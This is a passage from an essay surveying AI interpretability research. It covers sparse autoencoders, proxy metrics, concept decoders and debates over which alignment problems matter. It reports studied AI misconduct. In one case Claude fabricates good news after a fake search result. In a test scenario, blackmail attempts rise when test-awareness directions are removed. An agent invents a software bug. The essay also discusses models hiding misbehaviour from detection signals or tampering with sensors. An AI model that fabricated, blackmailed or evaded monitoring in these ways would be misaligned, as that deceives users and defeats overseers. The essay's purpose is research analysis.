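The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers worked out what five of the neurons approximately do. One, for example, stores the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. They used the idea to design a somewhat larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time. In many interpretability papers, that would count as success. But most of the other 11 neurons have too many connections to separate in this way, and the small errors in the approximations add up.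 The researchers still could not deduce how often the original network is right.

Large language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so ARC considers full understanding of its networks practically a prerequisite for full understanding of language models. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August talk on these networks, Hilton (2026) still described matching the accuracy of sampling as surprisingly difficult.

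These failures do not refute Gao's approach. ARC's networks were not trained to favour a few simple connections, and ARC's test is harder because it requires calculating from the weights how often the network is right. Gao's team only has to show that a circuit is sufficient and necessary for a behaviour. But the failures are a serious problem for the first step of Gao's theory of impact if he wants to explain dense networks too. They also show that people can identify several features correctly, and build something better from what they learn, while most of the original network remains unexplained.

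ARC hopes that algorithms will eventually produce these estimates without anyone having to read an explanation. It therefore describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls the search for mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet" and expects the organisation to grow rapidly.

### Is full understanding a possible goal?

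One commenter on Gao's essay asked what full understanding would mean. If it means that a person could answer any question about the system, the commenter thinks it is unattainable, because the world is very detailed, models absorb much of that detail, and no person can hold it all in mind.

Perhaps the person only has to answer one question at a time and can look up what she needs, as engineers do with an airliner's manuals. The commenter replies that to be sure of an answer, the person would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. Engineers can trust a page about the brakes because designers kept the aircraft's systems largely separate, but training doesn't guarantee that the parts of a neural network will be separate.

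A still weaker aim is to give answers that are uncertain but much more reliable than those of pragmatic methods. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this. But some components of a network make up for others that researchers disable, and some push against the correct answer, which makes even approximate explanations hard to trust. The commenter also saw no reason to still call this aim ambitious rather than pragmatic.

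Gao and DeepMind's team would still choose their next experiments differently. Gao would pick one that could improve feature quality or circuit faithfulness, and DeepMind's team would pick one that could help with a safety task. The commenter wants both kinds of work to continue, because ambitious projects seem especially likely to give researchers new abilities and to remain useful for very different systems. The objection was mainly to justifying a project by the value of a result that is probably impossible.

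Another commenter gave a reason to think that there is a limit to how useful pragmatic methods can be. Many of these methods find a signal of bad behaviour, and developers then change or replace the model until the signal disappears. It may disappear because the model has stopped misbehaving, or because the misbehaviour has become harder to detect. Developers who look only at the signal reward both outcomes equally. Using the signal to choose among finished models puts less pressure on it than training a model against it directly, so it should stay reliable for longer, but the problem remains.

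The commenter expects that ambitious interpretability could eventually achieve much more. Researchers who know what is causing the misbehaviour could correct the cause, and a deeper explanation might also be harder to evade under the same pressure.

The warning about signals is convincing, and Rohin Shah had given a similar one in his reply to Segerie. The claim about ambitious methods depends on how complete the understanding is. A partial explanation is another signal, and misbehaviour could remain in the unexplained part, which in ARC's 432-parameter network includes most of the neurons. The ceiling argument is a good reason to want full understanding, but it does not make achieving it more likely.

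### Training an assistant to interpret the network

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (Steinhardt, 2025), Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, an AI research organisation, thinks both camps are missing something. He agrees with pragmatic researchers that they need to test their work on actual behaviour, but thinks they pay too little attention to how networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones. Ambitious researchers do pay attention to this, but he finds their route very indirect and potentially impossible.

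He proposes that researchers train an AI assistant to interpret other models. They would train it with a large amount of data on a task, such as predicting the effect of changing an activation, that it could do well only if it had learned something important about another model's internals. They would also design the assistant so that people could extract what it had learned.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built an assistant of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Its *encoder* reads Llama's activations at each token (a word or part of a word), compares them with 32,768 learned concepts and keeps only the 16 that match best. Its *decoder*, a copy of Llama with some extra trainable weights, receives those concepts and a question about Llama, which it has to answer. The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to pass on concepts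 that are useful for many questions.

The first stage of training needed no labels. Huang and colleagues took passages of web text and divided each into three parts of 16 tokens. Llama read the first two parts, and the encoder passed concepts from the second to the decoder, which had to predict the third. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as whether the user was married. They trained the decoder on 78 kinds of assumption and tested it on two others, gender and age.

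The decoder's answers generally improved as the first stage got longer. After 36 million tokens, they were about as accurate as those of a similar system that could read all of Llama's activations. When the researchers replaced the encoder with an SAE, the answers were poor, so training the encoder and decoder together helped.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether people could understand the concepts, by generating a written description of each and measuring how well it predicted when the concept was active. With little training data, the new concepts scored higher than SAE features. With more data, SAEs that kept 50 features active overtook them, and beyond about 100 million tokens the new concepts' scores started to level off. This is a problem for an approach whose main attraction is that more data and compute should keep improving it. The researchers suspect the training task may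 be too easy.

An easy task also weakens the claim about understanding. Steinhardt expects that, with enough data and a large enough model, the assistant would understand the other model completely. But a decoder can often predict the next few words of a passage from its topic, without any information about how Llama works. Predicting the effects of changes to the network would be a more convincing test.

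The short list of concepts gives people something to check. In one case, Llama refused a harmful request and said it was concerned for the user's safety, while the decoder mentioned legal liability. The researchers looked at the list and found that concepts related to liability were active. They treat this as a speculative lead. But the concepts can be hard to interpret. In an example where Llama assumed the user was a man, the concepts listed as relevant were about the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

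### A discovery that began with a scientific question

Anthropic's July 2026 study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), is probably the best recent example of safety work led by the wish to understand. It starts from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that most of the brain's activity is automatic, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where a person can talk about it and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know whether language models have anything similar, and took no position on whether models have experiences.

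They used a tool they call the *Jacobian lens* to look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the activations affect the final layer's output at that point in the text and at later points. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to separate what the model is generally ready to produce from what it happens to produce in one context. The lens turns a given activation into a ranked list of words.

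When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy an unrelated sentence while silently working out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" in one layer and "seven" in a later one. In another experiment, Claude chose a sport and was about to name soccer. The researchers swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", and Claude named rugby instead.

A further test separated the part of each concept's representation that the lens can detect from the rest. This part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in the activations that represent the concept, but swapping it moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest was swapped.

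The lens also helped with safety investigations. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned fabricated results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. Claude ignored them and made up good news instead. While Claude was reading the results, the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection", which suggests that Claude took them for an attempt to manipulate it. This fits Gao's first reason well, since the behaviour alone had several possible explanations.

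In a scenario that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which Claude said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda suggests a less interesting explanation for part of this. Removing the directions may simply have stopped Claude from writing that it was in a test, and what a model writes affects what it does next.

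The theory also led to a new training method. If a model reasons with concepts it is ready to talk about, changing what it would say if interrupted should change how it behaves when nobody interrupts it. Gurnee and colleagues stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on ethical principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. On transcripts in which an AI agent had invented a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose to 0.22 when they removed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, but removing them from the original model made no difference. On a second honesty test, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement. Nanda liked the method but thought other theories could also have suggested it.

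Nanda accepts the main scientific claim, that models have a kind of working memory and that the lens gives partial access to it. He is "somewhat persuaded" that the lens is useful in practice, mainly as a source of hypotheses, and wants to try it in audits of Gemini. He and two junior researchers reproduced several results on Qwen, using only 25 prompts to build the lens. Their attempts with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of their own mistakes or because Qwen is less capable.

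The study is good evidence that a scientific question can lead to useful safety tools, but it gives much less support to the case for full understanding. In Nanda's terms, the lens shows some of the *variables* a model is using but generally reveals little about the *algorithms* that compute them. The workspace it finds accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in a layer's activations. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a model might carry out well-practised misbehaviour without using the workspace. Gao's second reason was that this kind of knowledge will last, and the study doesn't show that it will. Nanda thinks that tools that translate activations into words may work less well on future models that do much of their reasoning in vectors.

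## Does progress on a measure show progress toward the goal?

Researchers steadily improved sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the field's usual metrics throughout 2024, but in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on them. SAEs are the clearest case in interpretability of a bet that people scaled up and then scaled down. They are also unusually well documented, because several groups checked whether the better scores had made the method more useful.

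### Why SAEs attracted so much work

In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* reported that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could break a small language model's activations into features that people could often name. Google DeepMind's team hoped that SAEs would eventually do this for any activation in any model, which would have made many other interpretability problems far easier. An earlier progress update lists scaling SAEs to larger models as one of the team's two main goals.

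SAEs were also convenient to work on because training one requires no labeled data and every experiment produces a score that researchers can try to beat with their next design. By the end of 2024, researchers had published at least eight designs.

An SAE's encoder turns an activation *x* into a list that records how active each feature is. The decoder gives each feature a direction, multiplies it by the feature's activity and adds up the results to produce *x̂*, a reconstruction of the original activation. Training adjusts both parts to make this quantity as small as possible:

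**Loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × number of active features**

The squared distance between *x* and *x̂* is the *reconstruction error*. The number of active features measures *sparsity*, and λ sets how much extra error the researchers will accept to have one fewer active feature. (Many early SAEs penalised the features' total activity instead, because a count is hard to optimise.) Without the penalty, an SAE could copy the activation without separating anything. Researchers usually compare two designs by checking which has the lower error with the same number of active features.

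The formula contains no term for the concepts the model uses. Researchers assume that a model uses few concepts at once, so an accurate description with few features will probably identify the right ones, but the score improves whether or not they are right.

DeepMind's team therefore learned little from the gains. It says that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it learned hardly anything about whether SAEs could make activations readable. An error of zero would have been wonderful, but nobody expected it. A slightly lower error was hard to interpret because nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to do any particular job. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of SAE tests by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, says many researchers optimised this trade-off by default, despite its known limitations, because each alternative covered so little.

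### Tests against simple methods

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on detecting whether a user is asking for something harmful, a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar requests because an ordinary probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones in its training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful SAE features should have less opportunity to use accidental patterns.

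They trained the probes on 4,046 examples, some of which contained jailbreaks (text meant to get past a model's safeguards). They tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with different jailbreaks. Some of the test requests only looked harmful, such as one that quoted a dangerous instruction and asked for synonyms of its key words. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

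The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. A probe that used about 20 features could, and it did well on new examples of the familiar kind, but it was clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of request, but on unfamiliar kinds it fell by 0.048 with the original SAE and by 0.039 with one trained further on conversations. The information lost by the SAE therefore mattered mainly on unfamiliar requests, which could not have been learned from an average reconstruction error.

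The test had weaknesses. The linear probe was almost perfect, so an SAE could at best have matched it. The researchers had also used SAE features to discover that only the harmless set in their data contained questions, a flaw they corrected before the comparison. The correction probably helped the linear probe too.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test. They collected 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether an AI had written a passage. For each dataset, they picked the best of five ordinary methods on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the choices. Comparing the two scores shows what somebody would gain from having SAEs available, and choosing the method on validation data prevents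 researchers from picking the winner after seeing the test results.

With plenty of data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions where they thought SAEs should help. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer rare, flipped up to half of the labels, or tested on a different kind of text. SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of these conditions. One feature scored 0.99 at recognising the phrase "living room" in English, but 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French.

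Sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes looked promising at first when they used every word of a text instead of only the last. They beat the ordinary methods on 19.6% of the datasets tested, up from 2.2%. But the ordinary methods were still using only the last word. When the researchers built an ordinary probe that could use every word, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

The same paper tested the usual measure, reconstruction error, by comparing the eight designs. Newer designs generally reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of features, but probes built on them did only slightly better, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and Engels conclude in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

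*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods for detecting 500 concepts in text and for steering a model toward them. To test steering, the researchers pushed a model toward a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it answered ordinary instructions. Another model rated whether the answer included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, and the researchers combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 2.

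| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

To compute the difference in means, researchers average a model's activations on texts with the concept and on texts without it, then subtract one average from the other. This is one of the simplest ways to make a steering vector, and it beat the SAE features at both detection and steering. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature greatly improved detection, but only to about the level of a classifier that counts words. It did not improve steering, so a method can improve on one reasonable measure of usefulness without improving on another.

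The three studies are less independent than they look. All of them relied mainly on SAEs that DeepMind had trained for its Gemma 2 models, and Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both of the probing studies, though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results on a Llama model with another group's SAEs. Smith and colleagues say their own result was disheartening but would not have changed the team's direction by itself. The team changed direction because so many attempts on different tasks had failed, including attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge, and because nobody could point to many clear successes.

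### The evidence in favour of SAEs

Unlike probes, SAEs can reveal things nobody was looking for. DeepMind's team says they contributed to the discoveries about planning and name recognition, and helped find the hidden goal of a deliberately altered model. The team still considers SAEs powerful for this kind of discovery, but thinks researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset.

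SAEs were also good at exposing faulty data. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, a feature that was supposed to separate AI-written from human text responded mostly to punctuation, because the AI's texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The researchers could also find this flaw by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at what activated it most. But the SAE tools were much quicker, and the ordinary method could easily miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest pattern in the data. Kantamneni and Engels suggest that SAEs might win a contest in which people had to do many such investigations in a short time.

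One industrial application is an exception to the poor probing results. In 2025 Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the Japanese firm Rakuten described using SAE features to detect personal information in customers' messages. Their classifiers generalized well from artificial training data to real messages, which is close to the advantage Smith and colleagues had hoped to find.

The steering results have also changed. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that AxBench had been testing the descriptions language models wrote for SAE features as much as the features themselves. They instead used Stack Exchange posts, which users had tagged with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active mainly in posts with a given tag. They also adjusted the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, the features then steered about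 as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. In AxBench, LoRA had scored about 0.6 on the same model, compared with less than 0.2 for SAE features and about 1.07 for prompting.

This is only a partial rescue, as Jørgensen and Hansen say. They kept just the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the result is weak evidence about a typical feature. Prompting was still better, and it also improved with the new labels, perhaps because the topics were simpler. But Wu and colleagues had themselves warned, correctly, that poor descriptions were partly to blame for the low scores.

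### How well does a proxy predict the goal?

A score on a measure is useful to somebody choosing between methods only if it is correlated with what that person wants. Suppose the proxy and the goal both follow a bell curve (strictly, that they are jointly normal), and express each in standard deviations from its average. If their correlation is *r*, then

**Expected gain on the goal = *r* × gain on the proxy**

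If a team tries ten methods and keeps the one with the best proxy score, that score will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

| Methods tried | Proxy score of the best | Expected gain if *r* = 0.2 | Expected gain if *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 2.27 |

A team that tries ten methods with a good measure can expect to do better than a team that tries a thousand with a poor one. The figures are only averages, however. At *r* = 0.2, a method with a proxy score of 1.54 still has about a 38% chance of being worse than average at the goal, compared with about 7% at *r* = 0.7. Finding a better measure produces no new record to report, but time spent on it can therefore be worth more than time spent trying more methods.

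In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimated something like *r* for one pair of SAE measures. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored how interpretable each SAE was by having a language model describe its features and then predict which texts would activate them. They measured usefulness with the steering score from AxBench. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, so they agreed on about 65% of pairs of SAEs, where chance would give 50%. If the scores were jointly normal, *r* would be about 0.45, and the most interpretable of ten SAEs would be about 0.7 standard deviations better than average at steering. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, this advantage could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9 standard deviations.

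The correlation also depended on which SAEs and features the researchers looked at. It was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, but slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero among the two least sparse groups. When Wang and colleagues used only the features that were best for steering, it was about zero overall. Someone who wanted to steer a model well would be choosing among those features, where the interpretability score would no longer help.

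Steering is only a proxy for anything that would make AI safer. If interpretability were related to a safety goal only through steering, the correlations would multiply, so an *r* of 0.45 followed by one of 0.4 would give 0.18. Multiplying across steps also makes a long theory of impact fragile.

### Why nobody knows *r*

To calculate *r*, researchers need to measure both the proxy and the goal across many cases. Safety researchers mostly cannot measure the goal, because it concerns systems that nobody has built. A handful of cases would also give too imprecise an estimate. With ten pairs of results and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.86.

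Researchers can at least test their measures in an artificial setting where the right answer is known. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) generated activations from 16,384 features he had defined and trained 35 SAEs on them. Because he knew the true features, he could measure how well each SAE had recovered them and compare this with its benchmark scores. One version of sparse probing, which tests whether a few SAE features are enough to classify the data, had a rank correlation of 0.87 with actual recovery. One version of a test called spurious correlation removal had a correlation of −0.64, so it tended to give worse SAEs higher scores. Even at its standard setting, this test ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

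When Chanin changed the artificial data in reasonable ways, the correlation between that test and the truth ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. A team that checked only one of these settings might have trusted the test completely. We need a reason to expect a correlation measured on current models to hold for very different future ones.

His audit also helps explain why reconstruction error was so popular. Reconstruction error changes smoothly during training and separates similar designs more cleanly than any other measure he examined. When he compared four similar SAEs, only seven of 34 measures could reliably tell them apart, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. But a measure can be precise without being relevant to the goal.

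Measures of usefulness may be more relevant to the goal, but they tend to be noisy, which reduces their correlation with it. If a task's scores would correlate with the goal at *r* = 0.7 without noise, but three quarters of their variation is noise, the correlation falls to 0.35. For several of the measures Chanin tested, retraining with a different random seed changed which of the four SAEs scored best. The most reliable test of usefulness used Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, while an older version used five.

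### What optimisation does to a measure

Goodhart's law makes the problem worse than the table above shows, because the table holds *r* constant however hard people try to raise the proxy. Once publication or funding depends on a score, researchers look for anything that raises it, including changes that do nothing for the goal.

In a simple model, the proxy is the sum of how well a method serves the goal and some unrelated quirks. If methods vary as much in their quirks as in how well they serve the goal, *r* is about 0.71. If researchers then discover many ways to exploit the quirks, so that the quirks vary three times as much, *r* drops to about 0.32. When the highest-scoring of ten methods is chosen, the expected gain toward the goal would then be 0.49 instead of 1.09, even though the winning score would be higher because the quirks count toward it.

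For example, the sparsity penalty in SAEs depends only on the average number of active features, so an SAE can keep some features that are active on a large share of all words if others are active less often. Smith and colleagues found that these features often seemed impossible to interpret. They nearly eliminated such features by penalising them directly, which slightly increased reconstruction error. A team that cared only about the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error would have counted this as a step backwards.

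Smith and colleagues also describe an extreme case, an SAE in which almost every feature responds to one particular pair of neighbouring words, while a small remainder reproduces the activation. Its reconstruction would be perfect, and its average interpretability score would be excellent because nearly all its features would be easy to describe. Yet nobody would learn anything about the model from it. They recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active, which would expose the problem.

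A measure can become less useful even when progress on it is real. In Chanin's audit, the rankings that different measures gave four very different SAEs had a moderate average correlation of 0.44, but for four similar SAEs the average was only 0.08. As a field discards its bad designs, the remaining ones become more alike, and a test that once separated good from bad may not be able to rank them.

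### When a safety score follows general ability

A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues gave each of dozens of models a single capability score, based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and then checked how closely results on various safety benchmarks followed it. Many followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Others did not, such as MACHIAVELLI, which tests for deception and power-seeking in text-based games. The title refers to presenting an improvement in general ability as an improvement in safety.

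The models in that study are now old, and the individual correlations may have changed, but the method is still useful for funding decisions. If a safety score has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, general ability accounts for 81% of the variation in that score between models. The score will probably go up as companies build more capable models, whether or not anyone funds safety research. To show that a safety method raised the score, researchers would have to compare models of similar ability with and without it.

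A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with models' ability may still measure the right thing. More capable models may be less likely to repeat misconceptions, and this may make them safer. But the correlation casts doubt on the need for extra investment. A low correlation proves even less about whether a benchmark measures the right thing, since random scores would also be unrelated to ability.

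### What should count in a decision to scale

The strongest evidence is an improvement over a simple method on a task that does not depend on the new method's own concepts. Researchers should put as much effort into the simple method as into their own. Otherwise, their results may disappear when the comparison is improved, as the promising results of Kantamneni and colleagues repeatedly did. The improvement should be larger than the differences between repeated runs and appear on several kinds of task, including some not used during development.

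It also helps to compare a method with a version that should not work. Chanin cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with random features did as well as trained ones on tests of interpretability, probing and editing a model's behaviour. Where that is true, a good score on those tests is not evidence that training has found the model's concepts.

Internal measures such as reconstruction error, or Gao's scores for features and circuits, can still guide daily work. They are quick and precise, and a team cannot run 113 comparisons after every change. But these measures justify a larger commitment only if past gains on them have been followed by gains on outside tasks. The comparison of eight SAE designs is a good model for checking this. It required no knowledge of future AI systems, and seven of the designs had appeared by August 2024. Researchers could have run a version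 of it then, more than half a year before DeepMind's team cut back its work on SAEs.

A single failure on an outside task is limited evidence against a method because it can have several causes. Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons for theirs, including two with different implications for SAEs. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have struggled. Or the SAEs may have missed the relevant concepts, which better training might fix. One commenter on Kantamneni and Engels' post pointed out that the study used the same layer of the model for every task. Where that layer did not represent the relevant concept directly, an ordinary probe could still combine many weak clues, but an SAE probe limited to a few features could not. Nanda, who supervised the study, still counted the failure against SAEs because he had hoped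 they would be useful for more than discovery.

How much a run of failures matters depends on what people had claimed. As an invented example, suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that SAEs will transform interpretability. If SAEs are transformative, they should beat simple methods on about half of all reasonable tasks. If they are a specialised tool, they should win on about 10%. One failure lowers the chance that SAEs are transformative from 50% to 36%, and four independent failures lower it to 9%. The real failures were not independent, because they shared models and SAEs, so they should lower the chance by less.

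The same four failures are compatible with SAEs being a good specialised tool, which is roughly what DeepMind's team now believes. It thought the field's large investment had made most sense while SAEs might still transform the rest of interpretability. To justify cutting back, the team only had to show that its researchers could probably do more good elsewhere, not that SAEs had failed. It kept SAEs among its tools and said it could imagine returning to the research if somebody made significant progress on SAEs' main problems.

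## Does measurable progress draw work away from the hardest problems?

Researchers like problems on which they can show progress, so a field that rewards visible results may neglect problems that matter more. Its researchers would then be like the drunk man in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

John Wentworth, who works on a mathematical theory of concepts, opens *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) with this joke. He claims that most AI safety researchers are *streetlighting*, or choosing problems because they are easy, even though humanity's survival probably depends on solving other ones. He does not argue for this claim in the essay, but links to earlier essays by himself and by Nate Soares of MIRI, then explains how the field got this way. Even if he is right about the incentives, some researchers could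 still be working on the right problems.

### Selection by visible results

Wentworth's main explanation does not require anyone to make a mistake. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and switches to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge their answers. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Bob's results are easy to see. Wentworth thinks they do nothing about any likely bottleneck, but that is hard to measure.

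An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, 20% of those on hard problems and 80% of those on easy problems have something to show, and the rest leave. After two years, two people remain on hard problems and 32 on easy ones, so the share working on hard problems has fallen from half to about 6%. The same thing would happen if the easy problems were the important ones, as Wentworth acknowledges. In terms of the proxy formula, the field is selecting people by a measure whose correlation with the goal is unknown.

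Companies can select ideas in a similar way. Wentworth describes the head of an AI company who wants to be first to build AGI and also needs a safety strategy. One respected thinker says that alignment is far too hard for anyone to race. Another holds views that could be read generously as allowing racing, so the company adopts a version of them that favors racing even more. A later reviewer who disliked Wentworth's essay agreed that AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

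### The "flinching" explanation

Wentworth's second explanation is that newcomers flinch from hard problems. Unlike selection, this can explain why they drift toward easy ones before anybody has judged their results. In his example, a researcher called Carol is studying eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) when she notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Developers could then miss a failure and learn nothing from it. Carol briefly wonders whether she could manage without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start, and turns back to something easier.

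On Wentworth's account, a researcher who chooses an easier problem finds her reasons afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and say the problem would be impossible without it. She may say that her work is for near-term systems, which will then solve the harder problems. But Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider the matter at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

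He mentions a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. Apparently they very reliably made simplifying assumptions of this kind. But scientists also simplify problems deliberately, often successfully, so making such assumptions does not by itself show that someone is avoiding the real difficulty.

Wentworth adds that when a researcher flinches from the hard problems, anyone who argues her out of one excuse will soon hear another. The hostile reviewer called this armchair psychology about why other people fail to agree. The complaint is fair, because if every reply counts as an excuse, a researcher with a good reason for her work has no way to show it.

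One commenter suggested a partial test of Wentworth's arguments. If they are sound, he should be able to convince researchers that other people's projects are doomed, because researchers have less reason to flinch from that thought than they may have with their own work. The commenter doubted that he could. Somebody replied that one distorted belief can hide the flaws in many plans. For example, a person who cannot accept that an AI system might become vastly more capable than people will overlook problems in every plan that depends on containing it.

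Wentworth said the researchers he talks to usually admit their work leaves important problems unsolved, but still consider it valuable as part of a larger solution. Others can examine that claim without guessing at anyone's motives, by asking what the larger solution is and how the work would fit into it.

### Where is the difficulty?

A critic who says researchers are working on the wrong problems needs some idea of what the right ones are. Wentworth relies partly on *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*, a 2022 essay in which Soares surveyed the field's research plans. Soares focuses on a difficulty he calls the *sharp left turn*. He expects an AI system's abilities to start extending rapidly into areas far from its training, while its alignment fails to extend with them. He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for having children but produced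 a species clever enough to invent birth control.

One of the plans was a way to solve ELK. As Soares understood it, developers would train a second system alongside the main one to decode what the main system knows. The decoder would warn them as soon as the main system began to consider deception, and they would train that behaviour out. Soares saw three problems:

1. After the sharp left turn, a system may gain abilities without further training, much as people gained most of their technology through culture and not through their genes. Developers may then be unable to train the bad behaviour out quickly.
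2. The system may invent concepts that the decoder cannot follow.
3. A decoder that does keep up has probably become dangerously capable too. Developers then have to keep the decoder honest, which is the problem they started with.

He concluded that the plan assumes the hard problem away. He wrote the exchange as a conversation with an imaginary Ryan Greenblatt and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans he discussed.

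Wentworth uses ELK as an example of a hard problem that people avoid. Soares was criticising one plan for solving ELK, so the two do not contradict each other. But researchers can evidently choose a hard problem and still, in another critic's view, leave out the hard part.

Soares made an exception for interpretability and wanted people to put more effort into it, but he warned that the progress he saw did not rule out researchers never understanding an AI system well enough to redirect its aims after a sharp left turn. He was pleasantly surprised by how many plans had some bearing on the hard problem, but thought most researchers were working on other things. He considered the problem "normally hard", and would have been more hopeful if 200 people had been pursuing a hundred fairly independent approaches.

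His verdict on the field depends on his prediction of a sharp left turn. Someone who expects abilities and alignment to improve together, because developers train for both, will think many of the plans he rejects address the real problem. The streetlight accusation therefore rests partly on a prediction about how AI systems will develop, and people who disagree about that prediction will also disagree about which research is a distraction.

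### The comparison with GPT-2

Leo Gao, defending ambitious interpretability a year later, had some sympathy with the accusation but thought Wentworth was wrong to write off the whole field. He pointed to the history of language models. For years sceptics said that neural networks only matched surface patterns and so were no progress toward real intelligence. They were right about many of the weaknesses, but researchers were still making progress. When GPT-2 could write a short article about unicorns, researchers didn't know whether this was a first step toward general AI or an amusement they would soon forget. Gao thinks interpretability is in a similar position, and that it might eventually work very well or be a dead end.

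Wentworth answered that he could accept a field in which 90% of the work was poor, but that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular. Gao said the same had been true of AI research, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed an important paper on how models improve with scale when it first came out. Wentworth then agreed with much of what Gao had said about interpretability. He thought its culture was much healthier than that of other work on current models, and that it could plausibly solve the core problems if it had about ten times as long as he expects it to have.

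Gao's comparison is a good reason not to dismiss a method because it leaves the hardest part of a problem untouched. It is less useful for deciding what to fund, because many other curiosities of GPT-2's time presumably led nowhere. AI developers could also find out whether they were on the right path by training a larger model and seeing what it could do. Safety researchers can scale up interpretability, but they cannot check whether it would protect anyone from a system that does not exist.

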